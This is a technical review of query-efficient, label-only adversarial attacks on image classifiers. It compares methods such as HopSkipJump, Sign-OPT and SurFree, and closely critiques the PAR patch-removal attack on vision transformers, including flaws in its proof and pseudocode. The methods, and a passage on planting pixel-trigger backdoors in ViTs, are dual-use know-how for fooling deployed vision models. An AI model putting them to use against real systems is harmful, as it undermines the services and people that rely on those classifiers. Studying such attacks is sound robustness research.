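HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, makes use of the failures that the Boundary Attack throws away. It first finds a point on the boundary by bisection: it tests the midpoint between a misclassified image and the original, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Around that point it submits B images, each displaced by a tiny amount r in a random direction u_b, and estimates the direction that leads deepest into the wrong-label region:

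direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x\* + r·u_b) · u_b

The value φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, so the sum adds the directions that cause misclassification and subtracts those that don't. The full method also subtracts the average of φ to reduce random error. The attack takes one long step in the estimated direction, halves the step until the image is misclassified, and then bisects back towards the original image. On a flat boundary, 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions would give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is only about 0.02, which is still ten times that of a single random direction.

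*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches over directions rather than images. For a direction θ from the original image, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first changes. The attacker wants the θ with the smallest g(θ). Measuring g(θ) takes a whole bisection, but comparing two directions takes only one query: the attacker tilts θ slightly by a random vector u and submits the image at the old distance g(θ). A wrong label means that the boundary is closer in the tilted direction. Sign-OPT multiplies each of 200 random vectors by the sign of its result, uses their average to update θ, and measures g again. The signs show whether each tilt helps but not by how much, and the researchers prove that the search still converges if g is smooth.

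SurFree searches for closer boundary points without estimating gradients. Maho and colleagues take the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and one random direction. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line, and the closest point on that line must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point, so the attacker only has to search along the circle. SurFree tries angles of up to 30 degrees on both sides, largest first, and refines the first success by bisection. An angle of ψ cuts the distance by a fraction 1 − cos ψ, which is 13% at 30 degrees.

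This geometry also shows why random searches slow down. If the current image is k times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point is, one random direction among N dimensions cuts the distance by an average fraction of about (k² − 1)/2N, as long as that fraction is small. In the full pixel space, this is 0.3% when k is 30 but less than 0.003% when k is 3. Searching fewer dimensions can raise the gain if they include the useful directions. SurFree builds its random directions from smooth patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and makes them stronger where the original has more texture.

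Brunner and colleagues' Biased Boundary Attack keeps the Boundary Attack's moves but changes how it draws η. It uses Perlin noise, a smooth cloud-like pattern from computer graphics, which concentrates the steps in the low frequencies. It can also apply a pixel mask, which multiplies the step at each pixel by the current noise there, and it can add a gradient from a surrogate model. Brunner and colleagues tested these options in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, counting a distance below 25.89 as success. After 15,000 queries, the plain Boundary Attack had succeeded on 33% of the images, Perlin noise alone on 57%, the pixel mask alone on 44%, and the two together on 80%. Adding the surrogate brought the rate to 85%. Inception-v3 is a CNN, so smooth steps are clearly useful beyond transformers, though they may bring an extra benefit there.

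The Evolutionary Attack was designed for face recognition. It draws random noise on a coarse grid, enlarges the grid by interpolation and confines the noise to the centre of the picture, according to *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling* (Shi, Han and Tian, 2020). A grid of 56 by 56 points has one sixteenth as many values as a 224-pixel image, so the formula above would give a gain 16 times as large if the coarser grid kept the useful directions. Shi, Han and Tian doubt that a rule based on position suits large, complex pictures. But in their ImageNet tests the Evolutionary Attack came second for all twelve pairs of different surrogate and target models, perhaps because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

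The attack that came first was their own, Customized Adversarial Boundary (CAB). It makes three changes to the Boundary Attack:

- The standard deviation of η at each pixel value is proportional to the noise already there, and the attack alters only the 20% of values with the most noise.
- After failed queries, CAB moves the mean of η away from the average of the failed directions.
- Both step sizes shrink by 1% after each success.

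The argument for the first change is that a move removes the most noise when η points directly against the current noise. This is incomplete, because the move must also keep the image misclassified. The experiments are stronger evidence for the change. Starting from random noise on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, CAB reduced the median distance from 8.43 to 5.41 in 300 queries, while the Boundary Attack reduced it to 6.69.

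### Which of these attacks already treat regions unequally

Shi and colleagues write in the PAR paper that existing attacks rarely consider differences between regions, but in the abstract they make the broader claim that existing attacks neglect these differences. The broader claim is too strong, because in their own survey of earlier work they describe CAB, which has the same first two authors as PAR, as selecting sensitive regions.

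Other attacks besides CAB also favour certain areas of the image. The Evolutionary Attack favours the centre, SurFree favours textured areas, and the Biased Boundary Attack favours areas with more noise if the attacker turns on the pixel mask. Shi and colleagues test the Biased Boundary Attack without the surrogate but do not state whether they use the mask. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT draw their random vectors evenly across the image. Their estimated directions could in principle be stronger in the regions that matter most, but with a cosine of 0.02 almost all of the estimate is random.

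The criticism holds better if it is limited to the start of an untargeted attack. These preferences rest on indirect clues, and the clue that CAB and the pixel mask use is weak at that stage. Random starting noise is about equally strong everywhere, so the noisiest 20% of values are scattered across the picture. Each model patch would contain about 154 of them among its 768 values, give or take 11. A regional preference can develop only after the search has made the noise uneven.

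The clue is better in the setting where Shi, Han and Tian mainly tested CAB, because the starting noise came from a surrogate attack and was already stronger in some places than in others.

None of the seven attacks tests whether the noise in a chosen region can be removed entirely. An older method called Whey comes closer. As Shi, Han and Tian describe it, Whey divides the noise into groups to reduce it, but after a few rounds it tends to get stuck at a point where no single change helps.

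### Why the starting noise matters

If each successful step removes a fixed fraction of the noise, an attack that starts with twice as much noise will still have twice as much after the same number of successes. Shi, Han and Tian argue more generally that the expected noise after a query rises with the noise before it. They assume that an image is more likely to be misclassified the further it is from the original, and that the next candidate's distance is equally likely to fall anywhere below the current one. Their formula treats a failed query as if it left no noise, but the conclusion still holds if failures leave the distance unchanged.

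ViTs have an advantage before the search begins because attacks on them start with more noise. In the PAR experiments, the median starting noise was 96.25 on a small ViT and 58.60 on ResNet-101. If an attack removed the same fraction of noise from both, the ViT would be left with 1.6 times as much, even if its decision boundary were no harder to follow.

The starting noise matters much less when the attack can make many queries. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended in only two solutions, at similar distances from the original. After 1,000 queries, the attack is usually still far from such a solution.

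Several attacks therefore spend queries on finding a better starting point. HopSkipJump and SurFree immediately bisect towards the original image, while Sign-OPT compares 100 random directions and begins with the best. A surrogate model can save far more queries, but the strict label-only setting does not allow one. Shi, Han and Tian made adversarial images on one CNN and used them to attack four other CNNs on ImageNet. The median distances from the originals were 2.8 to 6.1 before the label-only search began. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack started from random noise and still had a median distance of 36.86 after 1,000 queries.

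Comparisons are fair only if every attack starts from the same image, as Maho and colleagues ensured in their tests. When two papers report different distances for the same attack at the same budget, the starting noise is one of the first things to check.

### How far 1,000 queries go

The attacks differ in how often they update the image. The Boundary Attack can make at least 500 attempts with 1,000 queries. SurFree uses six queries on a direction that fails and at most about 16 on one that succeeds, so it can explore at least 60 directions.

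HopSkipJump uses a batch of 100√t probes in step t, so the first five batches take 838 queries. At the published precision, each bisection adds about 26 more, leaving almost no queries for a sixth step. Sign-OPT needs at least 100 queries to choose its starting direction and 200 for each gradient estimate, so it can complete at most four steps.

While an attack collects probes, its best image does not improve. Maho and colleagues plotted distance against queries and found long flat stretches for the attacks that estimate gradients. Earlier papers plotted distance against the number of steps, which hid these stretches. If the query budget runs out during a flat stretch, the attack never uses the probes it collected there.

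*ADBA* (2024) also argues against the bisections because, early in a search, when every direction is still poor, the attacker can tell which of two directions is better without locating the boundary exactly.

The investment in gradient estimates can pay off later. Cheng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reported these average L2 distances:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
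|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Biased Boundary, without a surrogate | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

Sign-OPT trailed the Biased Boundary Attack at 4,000 queries and was far ahead at 30,000. Sign-OPT's designers reported no ImageNet results below 4,000 queries, so a test at 1,000 measures the attack outside their reported range.

Maho and colleagues found a similar reversal on ResNet-18. Within 1,000 queries, SurFree reached a distance of 10 or less on 57% of images, and HopSkipJump on 23%. QEBA, which estimates gradients in a smaller search space, reached that distance on 46%. By 10,000 queries, QEBA had the smallest average distance, at 2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump.

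Large batches of probes can still work in an attack limited to 1,000 queries. On a flat boundary, the alignment of an estimate grows with the square root of the number of probes, and the gain from a small step grows with the square of the alignment. One step based on 100 probes should therefore gain roughly as much as 100 small steps in random directions. Maho and colleagues saw this trade-off in HopSkipJump, where changing the number of probes altered the size and frequency of the gains but not the attack's overall speed.

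Chen and colleagues found that after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance was 9.75, about a quarter of the Boundary Attack's 36.86. In contrast, Shi and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack did better than HopSkipJump on both CNNs and ViTs.

Rounding may explain part of this conflict. HopSkipJump's probes move the image by only 1/150,528 of its current distance from the original. At a distance of 96, this changes a typical value by less than 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 255. The rounding that Shi and colleagues apply before every query would erase almost all of such a probe and make the estimated direction nearly useless. The Boundary Attack's sideways steps would survive because they change values by about 6 on the same scale. Neither paper tests this explanation, but if it is right, HopSkipJump's poor result at 1,000 queries is partly due to the image format,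 not just the number of queries it uses per step.

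## How unevenly patches tolerate the removal of noise

PAR relies on finding squares whose noise the attacker can delete while the model still outputs the wrong label. Shi and colleagues introduce a quantity called noise sensitivity to describe how much squares differ in this respect.

### Noise sensitivity

Let x be the original image and x′ a misclassified version of it, so that the noise is z = x′ − x. Pick a rectangle R and multiply the noise inside it by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

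z̃(κ) = κ · z inside R, and z̃(κ) = z everywhere else

Shi and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of R as the smallest factor that keeps the image misclassified:

Sens(R) = min { κ in [0, 1] : F(x + z̃(κ)) ≠ F(x) }

At a sensitivity of 0, the attacker can delete all the noise in the rectangle. At 0.3, 30% of it must stay, and at 1 even a slight reduction brings back the correct label.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a picture has four patches. The noise in each patch adds points to a score for the wrong label, and the model returns that label as long as the total is at least 8. At full strength, the noise adds 10 points, 2 more than needed. Patch A contributes 5 points and can lose 2 of them, so it must keep 60% of its noise.

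| Patch | Points from its noise | Sensitivity at the start | Sensitivity after deleting the noise in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | (no noise left) |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The attacker can clear C or D but not both, because together they contribute 2.5 points. Clearing C leaves only half a point to spare and makes every other patch more sensitive. A patch's noise sensitivity therefore depends on the noise in all the other patches and on how far the image lies beyond the decision boundary.

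### The maps for a small ViT

Shi and colleagues measured noise sensitivity on ViT-Tiny, a small ViT with 16-pixel model patches. They added stronger and stronger Gaussian noise to a picture until the model misclassified it. Then, for each of the 196 model patches, they ran a binary search on κ between 0 and 1 while keeping the noise in the other 195 patches at full strength.

Seven halvings determine κ to within 0.01. At that precision, a full map would take 1,372 queries, more than the 1,000 allowed for most attacks in the paper. PAR therefore tests only whether it can remove all the noise in a square.

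The printed formula for the search sets the pixels of the noisy patch to zero, not the noise in the patch. Taken literally, the search would blend the patch with a black square instead of the original picture. The accompanying text describes reducing the noise, so this is probably a notation error.

The maps vary strongly from patch to patch. Shi and colleagues point out that, for many patches, they could remove all the noise from that patch alone without losing the misclassification. As with C and D in the toy example, the maps do not show how many of these patches an attacker could clear together.

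The number of patches with a sensitivity of 0 also depends on the starting noise. PAR's algorithm doubles the strength of the noise each time it fails to fool the model, so the first success may be well past the decision boundary. The further past the boundary the image is, the more patches have a sensitivity of 0. If the attacker first bisected towards the original until the image was only just misclassified, as HopSkipJump and SurFree do, most patches that contribute to the wrong label would become highly sensitive. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore come from overshooting the boundary rather than from the ViT.

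The paper shows maps for a few example images but gives no average, spread or count of the patches at zero. Shi and colleagues marked error bars as not applicable on the conference's checklist. They base their statement that sensitivity varies greatly across a ViT's input on how these example maps look.

### When the label changes more than once

Binary search finds the smallest factor only if the label changes once as the noise shrinks. Suppose the image is misclassified with all of a patch's noise, correctly classified with half of it, and misclassified with none. The patch's sensitivity is 0 by definition, but the search gets the correct label at 0.5, moves to the upper half and ends somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It never tests 0, the only value PAR uses. A map could therefore mark a patch as very sensitive even though PAR could remove all its noise with one query.

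A path between a distorted image and its original can cross several boundaries. *Closing the Gap* (2023) illustrates this with eight randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, where a binary search may end at a boundary that does not involve the original class. The problem is most serious for targeted attacks, since an untargeted search treats all wrong labels alike. These examples do not establish how often a path enters the correct class and then leaves it again, which is what matters for noise sensitivity. Changing one patch also moves the image much less than removing all the noise. If noise of distance 97 is spread evenly over 196 patches, each patch holds a distance of only about 7.

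*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) had already used a more careful search. To measure the distance to the boundary along the starting direction, it moves outwards from the original in small equal steps until the label changes, then bisects only within the last step. On a patch, this search would start at κ = 0 and move up, and it would miss only stretches of wrong labels narrower than one step. With steps of 0.1, a map could take almost 2,000 queries before any bisection, which is too many for an attack but not for researchers measuring their own model.

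### A CNN beside a hybrid

Shi and colleagues also compare maps for ResNet-101 and a model called R26-S32. On ResNet-101, removing noise restored the correct label in only a few patches, whereas on R26-S32 the sensitivity varied greatly. They give this as one reason existing label-only attacks struggle on ViTs.

The conclusion does not follow easily from the maps. A map with a few sensitive patches among many zeros is uneven too. Shi and colleagues object to the Boundary Attack because the most sensitive patches hold back noise removal in the rest, but a few such patches could do this on a CNN as well. If nearly every patch on ResNet-101 can lose its noise, the CNN should be the easier target for patch-by-patch deletion.

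R26-S32 is one of the hybrid targets, so the comparison is between a CNN (ResNet-101) and a model that is partly a CNN. The starting noise also differs. Its median distance in the main experiments is 58.60 on ResNet-101 and 94.72 on R26-S32.

A much larger experiment offers some support for a difference between the two designs. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNets with the same recipe as DeiT models of similar size. They took 10,000 pictures that both models in a pair classified correctly and damaged randomly chosen model patches with 15 types of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much the error rate falls when 36 of the 196 patches stay clean.

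| Model | Errors with 96 damaged patches | With 160 | With all 196 | Relative fall from 196 to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.2% | 43.4% | 49.8% | 13% |
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 22.1% | 38.9% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 | 31.6% | 56.4% | 61.3% | 8% |
| DeiT-tiny | 14.6% | 35.8% | 55.9% | 36% |

Removing the noise from 36 patches restored the correct classification for far more images on the transformers than on the CNNs. Gu and colleagues observed that DeiT directs less attention to naturally corrupted patches, so a few clean ones may be enough for it to recognise the object. If so, an attacker who removes noise from random patches would lose the misclassification sooner on a ViT, and would gain more from choosing the patches well. This fits the maps, in which ResNet-101 tolerates noise removal almost everywhere.

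The support is indirect, however, because Gu and colleagues used corruption of a fixed strength rather than increasing the noise until each picture was misclassified, and they did not compare patches within a picture. They also found that LeViT, a hybrid, fell between ViTs and CNNs when they attacked single patches with optimised noise, which is another reason not to treat R26-S32 as representative of all ViTs.

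### Proposition 1 and its proof

Shi and colleagues use noise sensitivity to explain why steps of the Boundary Attack fail. Let z′ be the change that one step makes to the image x′, and suppose the step fails because the model now returns the correct label. Then undo the step inside a rectangle R but keep it everywhere else, and call the remaining change z′(R). Proposition 1 concerns two rectangles of the same size:

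if Sens(R₁) < Sens(R₂), then P(F(x′ + z′(R₁)) ≠ F(x) | failure) < P(F(x′ + z′(R₂)) ≠ F(x) | failure)

In other words, undoing a failed step in the more sensitive rectangle is more likely to restore the misclassification. Shi and colleagues conclude that sensitive patches are the likelier cause of failed queries. Their proof has four steps:

1. The starting noise is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance at every pixel, so its expected value is the same everywhere.
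2. Therefore the compression ratio, which is the change at a pixel divided by the noise already there, is independent and identically distributed across pixels.
3. The probability that such a ratio falls below a threshold rises with the threshold.
4. Undoing the step in a rectangle restores the misclassification exactly when at least one pixel there has a ratio below the rectangle's sensitivity. The more sensitive rectangle has the higher threshold and so the higher probability.

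The third step is correct, but the second does not follow from the first, because distributions with equal expectations can still differ. By the proof's formula, the variance of the ratio at a pixel is δ² divided by the squared noise there, so a pixel with twice the noise has a quarter of the variance. The sensitivities in the proposition are for one particular draw of starting noise. Averaging over every possible draw would make the pixels alike, at least before clipping.

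The fourth step has more serious problems. It takes a threshold for scaling a whole patch by one factor and applies it to single pixels. It also compares the ratio, which measures the change in the noise, with sensitivity, which measures how much noise remains.

Even if the ratio is corrected to mean the remaining fraction, the condition is far too easy to meet. If the starting noise is Gaussian and a sideways step is one tenth as long as the current noise, the step would cancel or reverse the noise at about 3% of pixel values, or about 24 of the 768 values in a model patch. Most of these values held little noise before the step. Practically every patch, including those with a sensitivity of 0, would then contain a pixel below its threshold. According to the proof, undoing a failed step in almost any patch would therefore restore the misclassification, which cannot be right for steps that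 change the whole picture.

The fixed thresholds are another weakness. Each one assumes full noise in all the other patches, but a Boundary Attack step changes every patch at once. In the toy example, cutting the noise by a quarter everywhere leaves each patch with 75% of its noise, which is above all four starting sensitivities. Yet the total drops from 10 to 7.5, and the model no longer gives the wrong label. The proof cannot account for this failure because no single patch has crossed its threshold.

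In that example, undoing the cut in A or B would restore the wrong label and undoing it in C or D would not, as the proposition predicts. But the example shrinks all the noise evenly, while most of a Boundary Attack step is random, and for random steps the prediction can be false.

A hypothetical picture has two patches, P and Q, and the wrong label needs at least 1 point. The model responds strongly to changes in P, but the starting noise there contributes nothing, and the noise in Q contributes 2 points. P therefore has a sensitivity of 0 and Q of 0.5. A random step then changes P's contribution by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, and Q's by one with a standard deviation of 0.1. About one step in six fails, nearly always because of P. Undoing P's part of a failed step almost always restores the misclassification, while undoing Q's part does so only about 6%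 of the time, which is the reverse of what the proposition states.

The example works because sensitivity reflects what the current noise in a patch contributes, while the danger from a random step depends on how strongly the model responds to that patch. The two will often correlate, so the proposition may be a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is false as a theorem about all images and classifiers.

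The argument also doesn't depend on attention, model patches or anything else specific to transformers, so F could be any classifier. Even a correct proof would apply equally to ResNet-101 and could not explain why label-only attacks leave more noise on ViTs.

In one empirical check, Shi and colleagues compare the sensitivity map of an example image with a map of the probabilities in the proposition and call the two "basically consistent". They don't make clear how they obtained the second map. If they calculated it from the sensitivity thresholds, the maps agree by construction. If they undid real failed steps and queried the model, the agreement is evidence for the rule of thumb, though from a single example and without a measure of correlation.

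### Other measurements of sensitive patches

There are better statistics on the related question of how much the position of a printed patch (a sticker) matters. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi pasted ready-made stickers at many positions on ImageNet pictures and recorded ResNet-50's predictions (*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, 2025). One sticker of 50 by 50 pixels fooled the model on 39% of pictures when placed at random, but 84% of pictures had at least one position where it worked. For the same sticker at 25 by 25 pixels, the figures were 19% and 79%.

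Position therefore matters greatly on a CNN, so uneven sensitivity is not unique to transformers. However, choosing the best of thousands of positions favours lucky hits, and a sticker hides part of the picture as well as adding a pattern. Kimhi and colleagues report about 110 million model runs for some 19 billion possible placements, although they call their benchmark exhaustive. They planned to add ViTs in a later release.

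Gu and colleagues concluded that the vision transformer DeiT is about equally sensitive to noise in all patches, whatever the picture contains. With full access to the model, they optimised the noise in one model patch and repeated this at each position. The success rate was similar across the picture on DeiT-tiny, but higher near the centre on ResNet-18. Because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be central, they also tested the ResNet on pictures with objects in the corners and DeiT on pictures with objects in the centre, and the patterns persisted. Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu and colleagues, was likewise nearly as successful on ViTs when it chose its patch at random.

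This result may not conflict with the uneven maps for ViT-Tiny, because the two measurements differ. Gu and colleagues averaged over many pictures, which can hide large differences within each one. They also optimised the noise for each position, whereas random noise contributes a lot in some patches and little in others by chance. If both results hold, a ViT has no general weak spots that an attacker could learn in advance, and the attacker has to search for removable noise afresh in every image.

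*One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024) sums the gradients for 1,000 images into a "perturbation sensitivity distribution map". On ViTs, the map shows a regular grid, with higher values at the centre of each model patch than at its edges. Patches near the border of the image also have more influence than central ones, which differs from the flat pattern on DeiT.

The map requires full access to the model and describes its average response to tiny changes. Noise sensitivity concerns the removal of large noise from one image, so a patch could rank high on one measure and low on the other. Deng and Zhou do not mention taking absolute values before adding the gradients. If they kept the signs, positive and negative gradients would cancel, and a high value could mean the model responds consistently in one direction rather than strongly.

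As a further test, Deng and Zhou trained ViTs with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model return a chosen label whenever a small trigger appears. A white square of 4 by 4 pixels worked 93.5% of the time in the corner of a model patch and 99.5% of the time in the centre, but only 96.6% and 97.1% of the time one pixel to either side of the centre. They warn that the training results are unstable, so the peak may be partly due to chance. They also found that other training methods can produce ViTs with different maps, so cutting the image into patches does not always produce the grid.

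The most recent measurement uses only a model's output. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, attack models that give text answers about a picture. They divide the picture into 49 squares, black out each in turn and measure how far the meaning of the answer shifts. Their attack then adds noise to the most sensitive squares, four at most.

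In targeted attacks on four models and three tasks, the similarity between the models' answers and the attacker's chosen text reached 0.80 to 0.88. With squares in random order, it reached only 0.67 to 0.74. Testing squares one at a time can therefore produce a useful ranking without access to the model's internals. But a text answer can change gradually, so the attacker learns more from each query than from a single label.

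Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores interactions between squares, because testing combinations would require too many queries. Pairs alone would take 1,176 tests for 49 squares and 19,110 for the 196 model patches of a ViT.

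## Removing noise patch by patch

With each query, PAR removes all the noise in one square by restoring the original pixels, then tests whether the image stays misclassified. It tests a few large squares first, then smaller ones inside those whose noise it could not remove.

### Making the starting noise

PAR needs a misclassified image before it can delete anything. It adds a random number to every pixel value, clips the result to the valid range and submits the image. If the model still returns the correct label, PAR doubles the strength of the noise and draws again:

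x_init = clip(x + ξ), with ξ ~ N(0, var² · I), and var ← 2 · var after each draw

Shi and colleagues call var the variance, but the formula squares it, so it is the standard deviation. Each doubling of var doubles the typical change per value and quadruples the variance. Every draw uses one query.

Doubling the noise with each draw finds a misclassified image quickly. If the first draw changes a typical value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255, the eighth changes it by 128 steps before clipping. But doubling can overshoot. If 33 steps would have been enough, PAR goes from 32 to 64 and starts with almost twice the noise it needs.

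In their experiments, Shi and colleagues may have raised the starting noise in smaller steps than doubling, or drawn several images at each strength. They spent 50 of 1,000 queries on the starting noise in a timing test, and 50 doublings would multiply the noise by about 10¹⁵. In their appendix, they mention only "a gradually increasing variance".

At this point, many label-only attacks bisect towards the original image, as Liu and colleagues describe. PAR skips this step and keeps the surplus noise, which makes its first large deletions more likely to succeed. This may not be the best use of the surplus. If the starting noise is twice as strong as necessary, bisection would roughly halve the distance in about seven queries, whereas PAR would have to remove the noise from three quarters of an evenly noisy image to do the same. Shi and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

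For a targeted attack, PAR starts from a picture of the target class instead of random noise. The noise is then the difference between that picture and the original, and each deletion pastes a square of the original into the target-class picture. A deletion succeeds if the model still returns the target label.

### Choosing the next square

PAR keeps two tables, called masks, with one cell for each search patch. The noise magnitude mask, M_N, holds the L2 distance for each patch, the square root of the sum of its squared noise values. The noise sensitivity mask, M_S, starts with a one in every cell, and a zero marks a patch where deletion has failed.

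The second mask's name is confusing because a noise sensitivity of 1 means that a patch can lose none of its noise, while a 1 in the mask means that PAR has not yet failed to clean the patch.

Multiplying the masks cell by cell gives the query value:

M_Q = M_N ⊙ M_S

A patch's query value is zero if the patch has no noise left or if deleting its noise has failed. Otherwise it equals the magnitude of the patch's noise. PAR picks the patch with the highest query value, deletes its noise and submits the image.

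The attacker can use a patch's noise magnitude to calculate exactly how much a successful deletion would reduce the distance. If the whole image is at distance D and the patch accounts for m, the new distance is √(D² − m²). But the magnitude does not show how likely the deletion is to succeed. An ideal rule would weight the gain by that probability, which PAR does not estimate.

In the first round of an untargeted attack, random variation in noise magnitude between patches is only about 0.7%, because a search patch 56 pixels wide holds 9,408 noise values. Clipping has a larger effect, lowering the magnitude of a completely black or white patch by about 30%. PAR therefore tends to test mid-tone areas first and very dark or bright ones last, regardless of what they show.

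### After a success or a failure

If the model still returns a wrong label, PAR replaces the old image with the new one and sets the patch's noise magnitude to zero. If it returns the correct label, PAR keeps the old image and sets the patch's value in the sensitivity mask to zero. Either way, the patch's query value becomes zero, so PAR tests each patch at most once per round.

The distance never rises during this process, and the attacker can stop after any query and still have a usable image. Rounding may erase HopSkipJump's tiny probes, but it cannot undo a deletion, because deleting noise restores the original pixels, which already have whole-number values.

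Once every query value is zero, PAR halves the width of the search patches, measures the remaining noise on the finer grid and resets the sensitivity mask to ones. The reset lets PAR revisit squares whose noise it could not remove all at once, because it may still be able to remove the noise from some of their quarters. Squares that PAR has already cleaned need no further queries because their quarters contain no noise. One successful deletion at a width of 56 pixels clears the same area as 16 deletions at a width of 14.

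PAR stops when the query budget runs out or when the search reaches a minimum patch size. Shi and colleagues set the minimum because clearing a very small patch removes too little noise to justify a query. If r equally noisy patches remain, deleting the noise in one reduces the distance by a fraction of about 1/(2r). This is more than the Boundary Attack's 0.3% inward step when r is below about 167, assuming both moves succeed equally often.

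On 224-pixel images, 7 is also the smallest whole number reached by repeatedly halving 56. Shi and colleagues tried a minimum width of one pixel, which used most of the 1,000 queries, but they do not explain how they rounded the widths below 7.

Earlier attacks had also searched from coarse to fine. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes one that uses the model's scores. It changes every block of pixels by a fixed amount, either up or down, and searches for the best combination of signs. It then splits each block into four and continues on the finer grid. RayS, which uses only labels, flips the signs of smaller and smaller groups of values. PAR applies a similar schedule to removing noise.

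### Why PAR does not need the model patch size

PAR uses only pixel positions and returned labels, so it runs unchanged on a CNN, which has no model patches. An attacker who does not know whether a ViT's patches are 16 or 32 pixels wide can start with squares wider than 32 pixels and halve them until they are narrower than 16.

The disadvantage is that the two grids do not line up. On a ViT with 16-pixel model patches, one deletion 56 pixels wide cleans nine model patches completely and seven partly. At 28 pixels, it cleans only one completely, and at 14 or 7 it cannot clean a whole model patch by itself.

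If a ViT responds mainly to whether a whole model patch is clean, widths of 32, 16 and 8 might work better, and they also divide a 224-pixel image evenly. Shi and colleagues do not test them, because all the schedules they compare on 224-pixel images come from repeatedly halving 112. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, criticise PAR for not adapting to the model's patches and propose an attack that does.

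### A worked example

Suppose an image has four search patches with noise magnitudes of 10, 8, 6 and 4. The total distance is √(100 + 64 + 36 + 16) = 14.70. PAR tests the patches from the largest noise magnitude to the smallest, and succeeds in removing the noise only from the second and third.

In the next round, PAR splits the two remaining noisy patches into quarters. If the noise is spread evenly within each patch, each quarter has half the magnitude of the whole, because the squares of the magnitudes add: √(4 × 5²) = 10. There are now four quarters of magnitude 5 and four of magnitude 2. Suppose PAR can clean two of the noisier quarters and three of the less noisy ones.

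| Queries | Noise tested | Result | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Fails | 14.70 |
| 2 | 8 | Succeeds | 12.33 |
| 3 | 6 | Succeeds | 10.77 |
| 4 | 4 | Fails | 10.77 |
| 5 to 8 | Four quarters of 5 | Two succeed | 8.12 |
| 9 to 12 | Four quarters of 2 | Three succeed | 7.35 |

After twelve queries, five of which failed, PAR has halved the distance. Twelve successful steps that each shrink all the noise by 0.3% would leave a distance of 14.18. Real attacks adapt their step sizes, so they can move faster than this, but each of the twelve steps would have to shrink all the noise by about 5.6% to match PAR here.

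The example also shows why PAR tests the noisiest patches first. The two successful deletions among the larger quarters reduce the distance by 2.65, while the three among the smaller quarters reduce it by only 0.78.

### The most queries a search can use

PAR tests each patch at most once per round, so the number of patches limits the number of queries. The table gives these limits for a 224-pixel image, excluding the queries for the starting noise.

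| Width of search patch | Patches | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 16 | 16 |
| 28 | 64 | 80 |
| 14 | 256 | 336 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 1,360 |

PAR would use the full 1,360 queries only if every deletion failed, and a budget of 1,000 would stop it before then. Only failed deletions add tests to the next round, four for each failure. If half of the deletions fail, the four rounds take 16, 32, 64 and 128 queries, for a total of 240. Shi and colleagues report averages of 203 queries on VGG-19, a CNN, and 247 on a small ViT, so about half of PAR's deletions must have failed on both models.

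If fewer than a quarter of the deletions fail, each round is shorter than the one before. When more deletions fail on a target, the method therefore removes less noise and leaves fewer queries for any attack that follows.

### Slips in the published description

Shi and colleagues give both masks a size of PS₀ × PS₀, where PS₀ is the initial width of a search patch in pixels. For a width of 56, each mask would have 56 × 56 cells. But the masks need only one cell per search patch, so the correct size is 224/56 = 4 cells in each direction.

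The exit rule contains a more important slip. In the pseudocode, PAR halves the patch width and then stops if the new width is less than or equal to the minimum. With a minimum of 7, it would stop on reaching 7, before testing any patch of that size. The text agrees with the pseudocode at one point, where it describes PAR as removing blocks "larger than the minimum patch size". The reported query counts do not:

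| Initial and minimum width | Ceiling if PAR skips the minimum width | Ceiling if PAR searches it | Reported average, VGG-19 | Reported average, small ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 and 56 | 4 | 20 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| 56 and 28 | 16 | 80 | 45.8 | 49.9 |
| 28 and 14 | 64 | 320 | 130.6 | 153.1 |
| 14 and 7 | 256 | 1,280 | 415.1 | 448.6 |

All eight averages exceed the ceiling for a search that skips the minimum width, so the experiments must have searched that width too. Queries for the starting noise cannot explain the difference, because even 50 extra queries would raise the ceiling in the last row only to 306. Anyone who implements the printed pseudocode with a minimum of 7 would run the version that the paper lists under a minimum of 14. Changing "less than or equal to" to "less than" fixes the problem.

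There are two smaller errors. The formula for the magnitude mask always uses the starting noise, but PAR must measure the current noise when it changes the patch size. Otherwise, squares it had already cleaned would seem noisy again. The pseudocode chooses the first patch of each new round from the old query values, which are all zero, instead of recomputing them. This would waste at most about one query per round.

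### What a greedy search can miss

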